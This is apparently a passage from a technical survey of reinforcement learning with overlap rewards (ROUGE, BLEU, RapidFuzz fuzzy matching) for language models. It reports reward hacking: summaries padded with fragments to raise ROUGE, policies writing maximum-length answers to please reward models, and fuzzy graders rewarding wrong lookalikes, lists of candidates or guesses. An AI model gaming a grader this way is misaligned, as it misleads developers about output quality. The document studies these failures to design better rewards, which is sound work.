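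Training with the reward raised GLEU on the test set from 52.75 to 53.98. Raters ranked the outputs of five systems at a time, and a program called TrueSkill turned the rankings into ratings. The reward-trained model's rating was 0.111, compared with −0.110 for the likelihood-trained model, −0.760 for the uncorrected sentences and 1.565 for human corrections. The reward-trained model also outranked four earlier systems. The rating also rose on the development set, from −0.052 to 0.169.

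The gains were modest, and the model remained far below human correctors. Some of its corrections also changed the meaning, such as turning the learner's "Fish firming uses" into "Fish shops use". But raters preferred its output on both sets of sentences, even though the second half of training had no likelihood term to constrain it.

### Summaries that scored higher and read worse

The best-known failure came from the software company Salesforce, where Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a model to summarize news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* (*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, 2017). The articles averaged 632 tokens after trimming, and the reference summaries averaged 53. Each article had one reference summary, which consisted of the highlights the news site published with it.

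They trained the model first on likelihood and then on ROUGE-L, using self-critical training. For each article, the model produces one summary by random sampling and another by taking the likeliest word at every step. Training makes the sampled summary more likely if its ROUGE-L is higher than the other summary's, and less likely if it is lower. The score of the model's default output serves as the baseline, as the group mean does in GRPO.

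Paulus and colleagues trained a third version on a mixture of the two losses. Five raters then scored summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which system had produced each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
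| Then both losses | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised all three ROUGE scores but made the summaries much harder to read and somewhat less relevant. The most common problem was a run of short, unfinished sentences at the end. For example, a summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix opened with two good sentences, then broke into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article scored 41.58.

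The padding rule from the previous section suggests why. At a ROUGE-L of about 0.39, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than about a one in five chance of matching in the right order. Words like "in" and "and" can easily exceed that chance near the end of a summary, but the specific name or number that should follow may not. ROUGE programs usually ignore punctuation, so the full stops probably don't lower the score.

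The same summary contains an error that the raters' two scales weren't designed to detect. According to the reference, Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of his teammate Nico Rosberg all season. The reward-trained model wrote that Button "has out-qualified" and "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain", but Button did not start that race. ROUGE counts these words as matches to the reference regardless of who the subject is.

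Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, and many stopped mid-sentence. ROUGE-2 scores on this task are low, around 15, so by the same rule an extra word raises the expected score if the pair it completes has more than about a 7 percent chance of matching. This low threshold may be why stopping earlier rarely improved the reward, although a pair of words is also less likely to match than a single word.

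### Mixing the reward with a language-modeling loss

The third version in the table minimized

loss = γ × reward loss + (1 − γ) × likelihood loss

with γ set to 0.9984. The likelihood loss is that of a language model, which learns what human summaries look like. Human summaries don't end in "In. And.", so any probability that the model gives to such an ending is probability taken away from the words that people actually wrote, and the loss goes up.

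A weight of 0.0016 on the likelihood loss can still matter because the two losses differ in size. The reward loss is multiplied by the difference between two ROUGE-L scores, which may be only a few hundredths. That difference is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so its effects partly cancel, while the likelihood loss pushes the model toward human text at every step.

The mixture kept 55 percent of the gain in ROUGE-1 and 39 percent of the gain in ROUGE-L. It also had the highest ratings of the three for readability and relevance. On a second dataset, from the *New York Times*, it kept nearly all of the ROUGE-1 gain (47.03, compared with 47.22 for the reward alone and 44.26 for the best likelihood-trained model), but Paulus and colleagues didn't collect ratings on that dataset.

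The likelihood loss keeps summaries fluent but does not make them accurate. For example, the mixed model's summary of the Button article is grammatical but includes the claim that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense.

Mixing the ROUGE reward with the likelihood loss doesn't always keep summaries readable. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) trained a stronger summarizer this way, using ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-1 rose from 42.24 to 45.62 and ROUGE-L from 37.44 to 41.60. But when three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles, readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10, a much larger drop than in the Salesforce experiment, and relevance fell from 5.82 to 5.48. The summaries often began sensibly and became meaningless as they went on. The paper doesn't give the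 mixing weight γ for this run, so the likelihood loss may have had too little weight for the new model.

ROUGE-2, which wasn't part of the reward, fell from 17.78 to 16.30, a warning sign that was visible without any raters. A related score also fell when Ranzato and colleagues trained on ROUGE. But checking for such a drop would not have revealed the failure at Salesforce, where ROUGE-2 rose.

Scialom and colleagues wanted to replace ROUGE, but the reward in their main experiments included ROUGE-L as one of three terms. The other two measured how well a question-answering model, given only the summary, could fill in names blanked out of the article. One version weighted the three terms equally. Another took its weights from a regression on human ratings, which reduced ROUGE-L's share of the weight from 33 to 23 percent.

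| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 42.24 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 45.62 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three terms, equal weights | 43.36 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Three terms, fitted weights | 42.71 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

As ROUGE-L was given more weight, ROUGE-1 rose and the summaries became less readable. With the fitted weights, readability was about where it had started and relevance had improved. Both three-term versions used a γ of 0.5, which gives the likelihood loss far more influence than it had at Salesforce, so the new terms may not account for all of the improvement.

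### ROUGE against a reward learned from people

A fairer test of ROUGE is to keep the system the same and change only the reward. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) did this in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, using a reward model trained on human ratings of 2,500 summaries. Given an article and a summary, the model predicts how much people would like the summary, without using a reference summary.

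For individual summaries, the rank correlation between existing metrics and human ratings was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.27 for ROUGE-L, and between 0.25 and 0.33 for BLEU, METEOR and two kinds of embedding similarity. More than half of the summaries that each metric scored as good were not good according to people. The learned reward had a correlation of 0.51 with ratings held back from its training.

They then trained a summarizer that picks sentences from the article and passes them to a second model for rewording. They used reinforcement learning only for the picking. With the original ROUGE reward, the summaries had a ROUGE-1 of 40.9 and an average human rating of 1.75. With the learned reward, ROUGE-1 was lower, at 39.2, but the average rating was higher, at 2.20. Raters scored the learned-reward summary higher for 75 percent of the documents and the ROUGE-reward summary higher for 15 percent.

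This test was small, with 20 documents and three raters, though the difference was statistically significant. It also shows that the form of the failure depends on what the policy controls. This policy chose whole sentences, so it couldn't produce broken ones, but it did repeat itself. Six of the ROUGE-trained summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two for the learned reward.

### Whether the reward caused the gains

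Translation researchers meanwhile struggled to repeat the early successes. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) called the training unstable in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, although they reached the best result of the time on a Chinese-to-English benchmark. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that the gains came from isolated experiments and were hard to obtain over stronger starting models.

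Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether the reward contributed to the gains. They trained a German-to-English model with BLEU as the reward, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

Their explanation is that training made likely words even more likely. A sampled output with a positive reward gains probability, and the model mostly samples words that already have high probability. Those words gain at the expense of the rest, whether or not they are the best ones, and this sharpening can raise BLEU by itself.

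They also simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of about 30,000. Training could bring the right word to the top within 100,000 steps if it began as the model's second choice, but not if it began third or fourth. In the real translation model, when the right word wasn't already first, it was fourth or lower about half the time.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, reran the comparison in two situations, using BLEU as the reward in both. In one, the model had already trained on the same kind of text, subtitles of TED talks. In the other, it had trained on a different collection and had to adapt to the talks.

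| Training on TED talks | BLEU, familiar text | BLEU, new kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Five samples compared with one another | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the references | not tested | 29.38 |

The constant reward barely helped on either familiar or new text. The BLEU reward didn't help much on familiar text either, which may be why Choshen and colleagues could hardly tell the two rewards apart. On new text, the BLEU reward made a large difference, especially in the versions that could push the model away from below-average outputs as well as toward good ones. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's case is more convincing here because a constant reward has no effect under GRPO.

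Neither team collected human ratings, so this evidence is limited to BLEU. It shows that a model can learn what an overlap reward measures, but not whether the translations improved. Supervised training on the same references also produced a higher BLEU score than training with any of the rewards. Kiegeland and Kreutzer considered the method useful mainly when developers can score outputs but have no references to train on.

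The doubts Choshen and colleagues raised don't apply easily to the broken summaries. The likelihood-trained model didn't write strings of fragments, and more confidence in the words it already rated most likely would be unlikely to produce them. The model seems to have learned to write them from the ROUGE reward.

### What separated the good cases from the bad

The tasks, models and raters all differed, so no single cause accounts for the pattern, but how much freedom the policy had probably mattered a good deal. A corrected sentence stays close to its source, and a caption is one short sentence. A news summary can use many different facts in many different wordings, and it is long enough to have room at the end for words added only to match the reference. Both teams that saw readability collapse found the damage concentrated toward the end of the output.

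The rewards also differed in whether they penalized the easiest shortcut. In grammar correction, that shortcut is to leave the sentence unchanged, and the version of GLEU that Sakaguchi and colleagues used penalizes it. In captioning, adding CIDEr to SPICE meant that endless repetition no longer raised the reward. ROUGE-L does not similarly penalize broken sentences.

A large rise in the score doesn't reliably show that the output has become worse. The overlap mixture of Liu and colleagues raised BLEU on captions by almost 4 points, and people liked those captions better than the originals. A larger gain did accompany worse output in the two summarizers that became unreadable, which gained about 3 points of ROUGE-1, while Google's harmless refinement gained less than 1 point of BLEU.

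A likelihood term does not explain the difference either. The grammar-correction model did well without one in its second stage, and the summarizer of Scialom and colleagues collapsed with one. But when Salesforce added the term while keeping the same model and ROUGE-L reward, readability rose from 4.18 to 7.04. This is the clearest evidence from this period that developers can keep an overlap reward and still avoid its worst effects, provided they have people read the outputs to check the balance between the reward and the likelihood term.

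## Whether overlap rewards still fail with current language models

The summarizers that failed when ROUGE was the reward were small models built for a single task. Today's policies already write fluently on many subjects before reinforcement learning begins, and developers can have a stronger model write the references. BLEUBERI (Chang et al., NeurIPS 2025) argued that BLEU now works about as well as a reward model trained on human preferences.

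They first checked how often BLEU gives the higher score to the answer people prefer, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better reply. For 889 of these questions, they had other language models write reference answers. With five references per question, BLEU matched the users' votes 74.2 percent of the time. Always picking the longer reply matched them 65.1 percent of the time, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters matched them 76.7 percent of the time.

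Chang and colleagues give two figures for a 27-billion-parameter reward model, 75.6 percent in their introduction and 77.6 percent in their results. The second is probably right, because it appears next to the 8-billion-parameter model's figure in the account of the experiment. The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument, since with 889 questions each percentage has a margin of error of about three points.

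One example suggests that BLEU was detecting whether a response followed the requested format. A user asked whether some investment advice was fraudulent and wanted the answer as JSON, a structured data format, with two named fields. Both chatbots correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only one used JSON. The JSON response had a BLEU score of 8.7 out of 100, and the other had 2.7. The reference answer also used the requested format, so following the instruction produced matching n-grams.

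Agreement depended on the quality of the references. With one reference per question, it was above 72 percent when Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o wrote the reference, but 60.9 percent when a model with half a billion parameters wrote it, which is worse than picking the longer reply.

This is an easier test than training, though, because the two replies came from different chatbots. GRPO compares rollouts from the same policy, which usually resemble each other more.

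### Training on BLEU

For the training experiments, Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, with reference answers written partly by humans and partly by machines. They ran the untrained model on these prompts and kept the 5,000 where its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained for one pass over those 5,000 with GRPO, using groups of eight rollouts of up to 512 tokens each.

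They did this with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All three are *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have had no official training in following instructions. Llama was too weak to start from directly, so they gave it supervised fine-tuning first. The table shows the average score out of 100 on four benchmarks of open-ended questions, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

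| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU achieved 89 percent of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model and 61 percent on the smaller one, and slightly exceeded it on Llama. The random reward, a control that the older translation experiments often lacked, did nothing for the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains came from BLEU.

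BLEU rewards compare less favorably with supervised fine-tuning. One pass of supervised training involves far fewer updates than one pass of GRPO, and when Chang and colleagues matched the number of updates, supervised training beat BLEU on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. As Kiegeland and Kreutzer concluded for translation, a developer who has good references may not need BLEU as a reward.

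### Looking for signs of gaming

A language model judged the answers on all four benchmarks, so a policy could conceivably learn to score well without writing better answers. Two of the paper's authors therefore compared 120 pairs of answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained on BLEU and one on the reward model, without knowing which was which. One found the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5 percent of pairs, and the other in 52.5 percent. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in 47.5 percent of pairs. Where both had a clear preference, they agreed only moderately more often than chance. The test is good evidence against a collapse like the one at Salesforce, but it's too small to show that the two rewards are equally good.

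The smaller BLEU-trained Qwen model began 51.6 percent of its answers with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27.1 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the references contain the word, so it can't have earned much reward and probably wasn't gaming. The models trained on the reward model said "Sure!" even more often. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from Qwen's original training. BLEU would also do little to suppress it, since one unmatched word in an answer of several hundred barely changes the score.

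The answers weren't unusually padded either. The larger Qwen model averaged 686 tokens per answer after BLEU training, compared with 554 after training with the reward model and 947 after one pass of supervised training.

The most surprising result is that the BLEU-trained model did at least as well on factual accuracy as the one trained on the reward model. It scored higher on two sets of questions (89.0 to 87.0, and 54.2 to 50.5) and the same on a third. The scores come from VeriScore, an automatic test that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against web search results. The score rises with the share of claims that the search supports and, up to a limit, with the number of supported claims.

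But VeriScore doesn't check whether the answer is correct. When asked the age of the world's oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, and got her birthday wrong. It added that she had lived through both world wars and seen many technological advances. VeriScore marked most of the 19 claims in this answer as supported. The other two models also named Tanaka, so BLEU didn't cause the error, but the example is a reason to be cautious about a lead of two to four points.

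### Experiments that found overlap rewards weaker

Jiang, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), using 10,000 prompts, references written by GPT-4o-mini, and a newer reward model. Training Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward raised its average on five benchmarks from 11.6 to 31.6, but the reward model raised it to 37.3 and supervised fine-tuning to 36.3. The order was the same for the 3B model, which averaged 28.8 with the reward model, 26.7 with supervised fine-tuning and 23.8 with BLEU.

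These results differ from BLEUBERI's on how good BLEU is, but both indicate that it works. One of the five benchmarks, IFEval, uses code to check instructions such as word limits, so a policy can't raise its score by writing text that merely appeals to a judge. BLEU training raised the 7B model's IFEval score from 24.7 to 39.5 and left its knowledge, mathematics and programming scores roughly unchanged.

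The choice of prompts may explain part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random, but BLEU rewards seem to work best with hard prompts. When Chang and colleagues trained the same 7B model on 1,000 prompts, it averaged 45.3 with the hardest prompts and 40.7 with random ones. It averaged 33.4 with the easiest, slightly less than with no training.

Jiang and colleagues also built a better overlap reward. A language model picks out the keywords in the reference, about 15 percent of its words, and groups them by the point they support. For each point, the grader makes two lists of the keywords, one in the order they occur in the reference and one in the order they occur in the rollout. It then finds the longest common subsequence of the two lists and divides its length by that of the longer list. This score makes up half of the total reward, and the other half comes from code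 that checks style, including length and formatting. The 7B model trained this way averaged 39.8, higher than the one trained with the reward model.

Dividing by the length of the longer list turned out to be essential. Suppose the reference has 20 keyword mentions and a rollout repeats all of them twice. The common subsequence is 20 and the longer list is 40, so the score is 0.5. If the grader only measured recall, the share of reference keywords present, the rollout would get 1.0. Current models exploit a recall reward just as this arithmetic predicts. Jiang and colleagues tried one on the 3B model, and its average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, about the same as with no keyword reward at all. The policy had learned to write extremely long answers that covered more keywords.

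BLEU-trained models trailed by a wider margin in another comparison. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) used four chat and creative-writing benchmarks to test the models that Chang and colleagues had released. The BLEU-trained Qwen model averaged 19.7, and a model trained from the same base with a strong reward model averaged 30.2. For Llama, the figures were 11.6 and 24.0. But the competing models had trained on different prompts and wrote out a plan before answering, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone. On one benchmark, the BLEU-trained Qwen model scored higher, 12.8 to 10.8.

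### When people and model judges disagree

ROUGE-L did worse than BLEU in an experiment by Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, which shares an author with BLEUBERI. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen models on about 29,500 prompts, many of them questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The rewards they tested included ROUGE-L, a reward model, and PrefBERT, a small model they had trained to rate an answer against a reference. GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated the 3B models' answers to 150 sampled prompts without seeing the models' names.

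| Reward | 1.5B model, GPT-4 | 3B model, GPT-4 | 3B model, people | 3B model, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

By GPT-4's ratings, the ROUGE-L reward made the 3B model worse and the 1.5B model much worse. Human raters thought it made the 3B model very slightly better, but they did not rate the 1.5B model, where the damage looks most serious.

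The ROUGE-L score rose by only about 0.05 during training. The 3B model's answers became more generic, and the share of repeated word pairs in them rose from 4.7 to 8.6 percent. When asked to sort some AI technologies into categories, for example, the model defined each one instead. Definitions probably share many words with the reference whether or not they answer the question. Li and colleagues attribute the vagueness to a weak training signal, since the scores hardly changed. They may be right, although GRPO magnifies small differences in score.

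Gaming was more obvious with the reward model. By the 60th step, the policy was writing the maximum of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 rated these long answers highly, but people ranked them below the untrained model's answers. GPT-4's ratings alone would have put ROUGE-L well behind the reward model, while the human ratings put it well ahead.

Newer reward models have the same weakness. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained policies for counseling and creative writing, and in both, the reward model's score kept rising after the quality of the answers had begun to fall. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a first training recipe that peaked early and then collapsed because the policy exploited its reward model. The final recipe subtracts a length penalty. Developers therefore need to monitor reward models as well as BLEU, which at least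 has a fixed formula they can inspect for loopholes.

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) got a mixed result with ROUGE-L in *Shaping Explanations*. They trained a model to explain answers to the Italian medical-school entrance exam, adding ROUGE-L to the rewards for the right answer, the right format and visible reasoning. Three language models compared the explanations in pairs, which gave each version an Elo rating. The ROUGE-L version scored 1507, above the original model (1467) and a version rewarded by a language-model judge (1481), but below a version rewarded for embedding similarity (1554).

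A 40-point lead means winning about 56 percent of comparisons. Even that lead is hard to attribute to ROUGE-L, because no run used only the other three rewards. A version trained only on textbooks, without reinforcement learning, scored 1504.

### When overlap is a usable reward

The references have to be better than what the policy already writes. This may explain most of the disagreement between BLEUBERI and the ROUGE-L experiment. Chang and colleagues started from three base models, all of which improved with supervised training on their references. When Li and colleagues trained already polished models on their own references, the 3B model's GPT-4 rating fell from 3.59 to 2.59. Those references included casual Reddit answers, some of them wrong. An overlap reward pulls the policy toward the same texts, though more gently. A short supervised run is therefore a useful test that takes little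 compute. If it makes the answers worse, overlap with those references is a poor reward.

The rollouts in a group must also differ in ways that overlap can detect. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, one base model replied with a programming exercise and some Korean. BLEU easily distinguishes that from a proper answer, so a policy that sometimes produces each can improve a lot. Once nearly every rollout is a sensible answer, the remaining differences in BLEU depend more on phrasing. This would explain why easy prompts did not improve the policy, and it suggests that BLEU eventually stops helping. When the number of hard prompts increased from 1,000 to 5,000, the average score with the reward model rose from 44.1 to 45.9, while the average with BLEU fell from 45.3 to 44.6. These differences are small and the additional prompts were less hard, but nobody has shown that BLEU continues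 to help over a long run.

Some gaming also appears only in long training runs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques similar to human ones. When the score measured recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. An F-score worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating the same critique. The similarity was judged by a language model rather than by counting n-grams, and the remedy was to tell the judge to check for repeats first. BLEU's clipping has a similar effect because it limits the credit for repeated n-grams.

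Reference length matters when BLEU is the reward. When Chang and colleagues used references by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained model averaged 34.6, about the same as without training, while references by Claude gave 42.4. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, but rollouts were capped at 512, so BLEU's brevity penalty probably dominated the reward. Against a 670-token reference, going from 400 tokens to 500 raises the score by 40 percent at the same precision, whatever the extra text contains. Checking BLEU's agreement with human preferences would have provided little warning, since BLEU with Gemini's references still matched people's votes 69.5 percent of the time.

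The answers should be long, and their quality should depend on many parts of the text. A good 300-word answer covers the right points, uses the right terms and has the right format, and each of these adds matching n-grams. BLEU barely penalizes individual errors in such an answer. A rollout that copies a 300-word reference but gets one number in the middle wrong still scores 0.99. That is tolerable when the number is a small part of what the reader wanted and rollouts differ in dozens of other ways that affect the score.

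When a short factual answer depends on one number, BLEU can score a wrong answer above a correct one. In the lease example, the answer with the wrong notice period gets a BLEU of 0.49, and the correct "Sixty days" gets 0 without smoothing. Mathematics has a similar problem, because "0.5" and "1/2" are equal but share no words. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed poorly with people on mathematics and reasoning questions, and best on writing and code.

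BLEUBERI's success therefore says little about tasks with one-phrase answers. Chang and colleagues removed every training example whose reference was shorter than 10 tokens.

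## Edit-distance matching and credit for near misses

When an answer is only a date, a name or an invoice number, developers can compare characters instead of words. OpenAI and Microsoft both offer this as `fuzzy_match`, which gives partial credit to answers spelled almost like the reference. This is useful when a nearly identical spelling means a nearly correct answer, but often it doesn't.

The best-known measure of this kind is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string of text into another. "5 mg" is one insertion away from "50 mg", and "60 days" is one substitution away from "90 days". A program finds the distance by working up from shorter strings. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of the output and the first j characters of the reference. If either number is 0, the distance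 is the other number. Otherwise it is the smallest of these:

- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes a character from the output
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts one
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the i-th character of the output differs from the j-th of the reference

### The ratio in RapidFuzz

OpenAI and Microsoft both say that `fuzzy_match` uses RapidFuzz, a free library. Its front page is titled *Rapid fuzzy string matching in Python and C++ using the Levenshtein Distance*, but its basic function, `ratio`, uses a slightly different measure called the Indel distance. This allows only insertions and deletions, so replacing a character counts as 2. If the two strings have c and r characters, and their longest common subsequence has L, the source code in RapidFuzz's *Indel_impl.hpp* computes the distance as c + r − 2L. Dividing by the total length and subtracting from 1 gives

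ratio = 2L / (c + r)

This is the F-score version of ROUGE-L, with characters in place of words. (RapidFuzz reports it on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores here run from 0 to 1.)

| Reference | Output | Correct? | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 50 mg | No | 0.89 |
| 5 mg | five milligrams | Yes | 0.32 |
| INV-20418 | INV-20481 | No | 0.89 |
| 2024-03-12 | 2024-03-21 | No | 0.90 |
| 2024-03-12 | 12 March 2024 | Yes | 0.35 |
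| heart attack | myocardial infarction | Yes | 0.30 |

A pass threshold wouldn't fix this, because one wrong character in a string of n characters gives a score of (n − 1)/n, which rises with length. A 22-character German bank account number with one wrong character scores 0.95, while "Jon" for "John" scores 0.86, so any threshold that accepts the misspelled name also accepts the wrong account number.

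Numbers have a similar problem. If the reference price is 19.99, an output of 20.00 scores 0.20 and an output of 1999 scores 0.89.

OpenAI's guide suggests a text-similarity or model grader for the arguments that a model passes to a software tool, because an exact check is too strict if the model writes 1 instead of 1.0 or abbreviates the name of a state. But text similarity can score a wrong value above a correct one. Against a reference of "1.0", `ratio` gives 0.50 to "1" and 0.80 to "10". Against "California", it gives 0.17 to "CA" and 0.56 to "Colorado". Converting numbers, dates and abbreviations to a standard form before an exact check would accept the correct variants without rewarding wrong values.

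Still, `ratio` gives a 1 only to identical strings, so a near miss never outscores an answer written exactly like the reference. Near misses do harm in groups where no answer matches exactly. If the reference is "5 mg" and a group contains several answers of "five milligrams" and one of "50 mg", training pushes the policy toward ten times the right dose.

Edit-distance credit can also teach a policy to guess. Suppose one digit of an invoice number is smudged, and the developer gives 0.5 for answering "unreadable". With an exact check, guessing the digit earns 0.1 on average, so the honest answer earns more. With `ratio`, a wrong digit still earns 0.89, so guessing earns 0.90 on average.

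### Functions that ignore extra words

RapidFuzz has other functions for strings that contain the same words in a different order or with additions. The most generous of the common ones is `token_set_ratio`. It splits both strings into words, ignores order and repetition, and separates shared words from the rest. If one string has at least one word and all its words appear in the other, the score is 100. According to the documentation, this holds "regardless of extra content in the longer string".

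The rule gives full marks whether the output contains the whole reference plus anything else or is only a small part of the reference. "guilty" therefore gets full marks when the reference is "not guilty", and the single word "the" gets full marks against any sentence that contains it. Three of the bad answers to the aspirin question also score 100: the one without "not", the one in reverse and the one that stops too early. The correct paraphrase scores lower because it and the reference each contain words that the other lacks.

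`WRatio` takes the best of several scores after multiplying some of them by a discount, which depends on the lengths of the strings. According to the code in RapidFuzz's *fuzz_impl.hpp*, it works as follows:

- If the longer string is less than 1.5 times as long as the shorter one, the score is the higher of `ratio` and 0.95 times a word-based score that includes the subset rule.
- If it is 1.5 to 8 times as long, the function also looks for the shorter string inside the longer one. A complete match there earns 0.90, and a single shared word earns at least 0.855.
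- If it is at least 8 times as long, those two figures fall to 0.60 and 0.57.

`WRatio` gives "the weather is nice today" a score of 0.855 because it is half as long as the aspirin reference and shares the word "the" with it. The correct paraphrase scores lower because it is almost as long as the reference, so the rule about a single shared word doesn't apply.

Capital letters and punctuation also affect these scores. Since version 3.0, RapidFuzz has compared strings as they are unless the developer asks it to clean them up first. In one of its examples, a sentence has a `ratio` of 0.21 with the same sentence in capitals. OpenAI's sample Python grader turns this cleaning on.

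### Credit for listing several answers

A policy that isn't sure of the answer can name several candidates. Unlike a lookalike, this output contains the right answer, but the reader still doesn't know which candidate it is.

Suppose the reference is either "Canberra" or "Brisbane", and the policy assigns them equal probability. If it outputs only the wrong city, all three functions give it 0.375 for the letters the two names share. Outputting a single city therefore scores (1 + 0.375)/2 ≈ 0.69 on average.

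| Function | One guess | "Brisbane Canberra" | Naming both pays if confidence in the better guess is |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ratio` | 0.69 | 0.64 | Never |
| `WRatio` | 0.69 | 0.90 | Below 84 percent |
| `token_set_ratio` | 0.69 | 1.00 | Below 100 percent |

Under `ratio`, the extra city lengthens the output and lowers the score enough that naming both cities doesn't raise the expected score. Under `token_set_ratio`, each added candidate with any chance of being right raises the expected score, and there is no limit on length. A policy asked to extract one name from a document could return the whole document.

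An all-or-nothing check can have the same weakness. OpenAI's string check, when set to accept any output that contains the reference, gives full marks to a list that includes it. Requiring a single value in a fixed field helps only if the policy can't put a list in that field.

### Which function the hosted grader uses

OpenAI says only that `fuzzy_match` uses "rapidfuzz", and Microsoft refers to "the RapidFuzz algorithm", but the library has many functions and neither company specifies which one it runs. OpenJudge, a library of graders, lets developers choose the function for its fuzzy match.

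The Python grader in OpenAI's guide uses `WRatio`, and OpenAI (2025) used `token_set_ratio` in a tutorial on clinical phrases. Both are custom graders, so they don't show what the built-in grader does.

Grading the output "guilty" against the reference "not guilty" would help identify the matching function. A score of 0.75 would point to `ratio`, 0.90 to `WRatio`, and 1.0 to `token_set_ratio` or another function that ignores leftover words. Until a developer runs that test, it is safer to assume that lists may be rewarded. The problem with lookalikes exists whichever of the three functions is used, because the three wrong answers in the first table score the same under all of them.

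### The argument for a smooth score

OpenAI's advice to use a smooth score rests on an argument with several steps.

On hard prompts, an exact check often gives every response in a group a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from that group. If the policy succeeds at a task 0.5 percent of the time, only about 4 percent of groups of eight contain a success. OpenAI tells customers that reinforcement fine-tuning can't improve a model with a success rate of zero.

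A graded score can still distinguish between two failures. *BOW* (2025) makes this point about training models to reason about the next word of a text. Unlike a hit-or-miss reward, which scores all wrong guesses the same, a graded reward can credit reasoning that narrows the possibilities.

The argument then assumes that higher-scoring failures are closer to success, so that making them more likely will eventually produce correct answers. The earlier steps hold for almost any graded score, including one based on the number of commas, but this assumption depends on the task and fails for invoice numbers and doses.

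The argument does hold in a simple experiment. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a film line, "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". One reward was 1 if the output contained the line and 0 otherwise, with a length penalty to stop models from earning it by rambling. The other used the Levenshtein distance to the line. To vary the models' starting points, they first fine-tuned some copies to produce the line and others to avoid it.

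With the all-or-nothing reward, the initial probability of producing the line largely decided whether a model learned it. Copies that had practiced the line learned quickly. Without practice, Qwen2-7B started at about 3.5 percent, made no progress for 40 steps and then succeeded. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 percent and never learned the line, and neither did the copies trained to avoid it. Clay and colleagues found that a sufficiently detailed and correct graded reward can teach a model even outputs it would almost never have produced.

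But this task suits edit distance unusually well because the target is a fixed string. Every correct character is part of the goal, and the policy can keep it while it fixes the rest. An invoice number, by contrast, is different for each prompt, so making "INV-20481" more likely on one invoice doesn't teach the policy to copy the digits correctly on the next.

### How partial credit can hold training back

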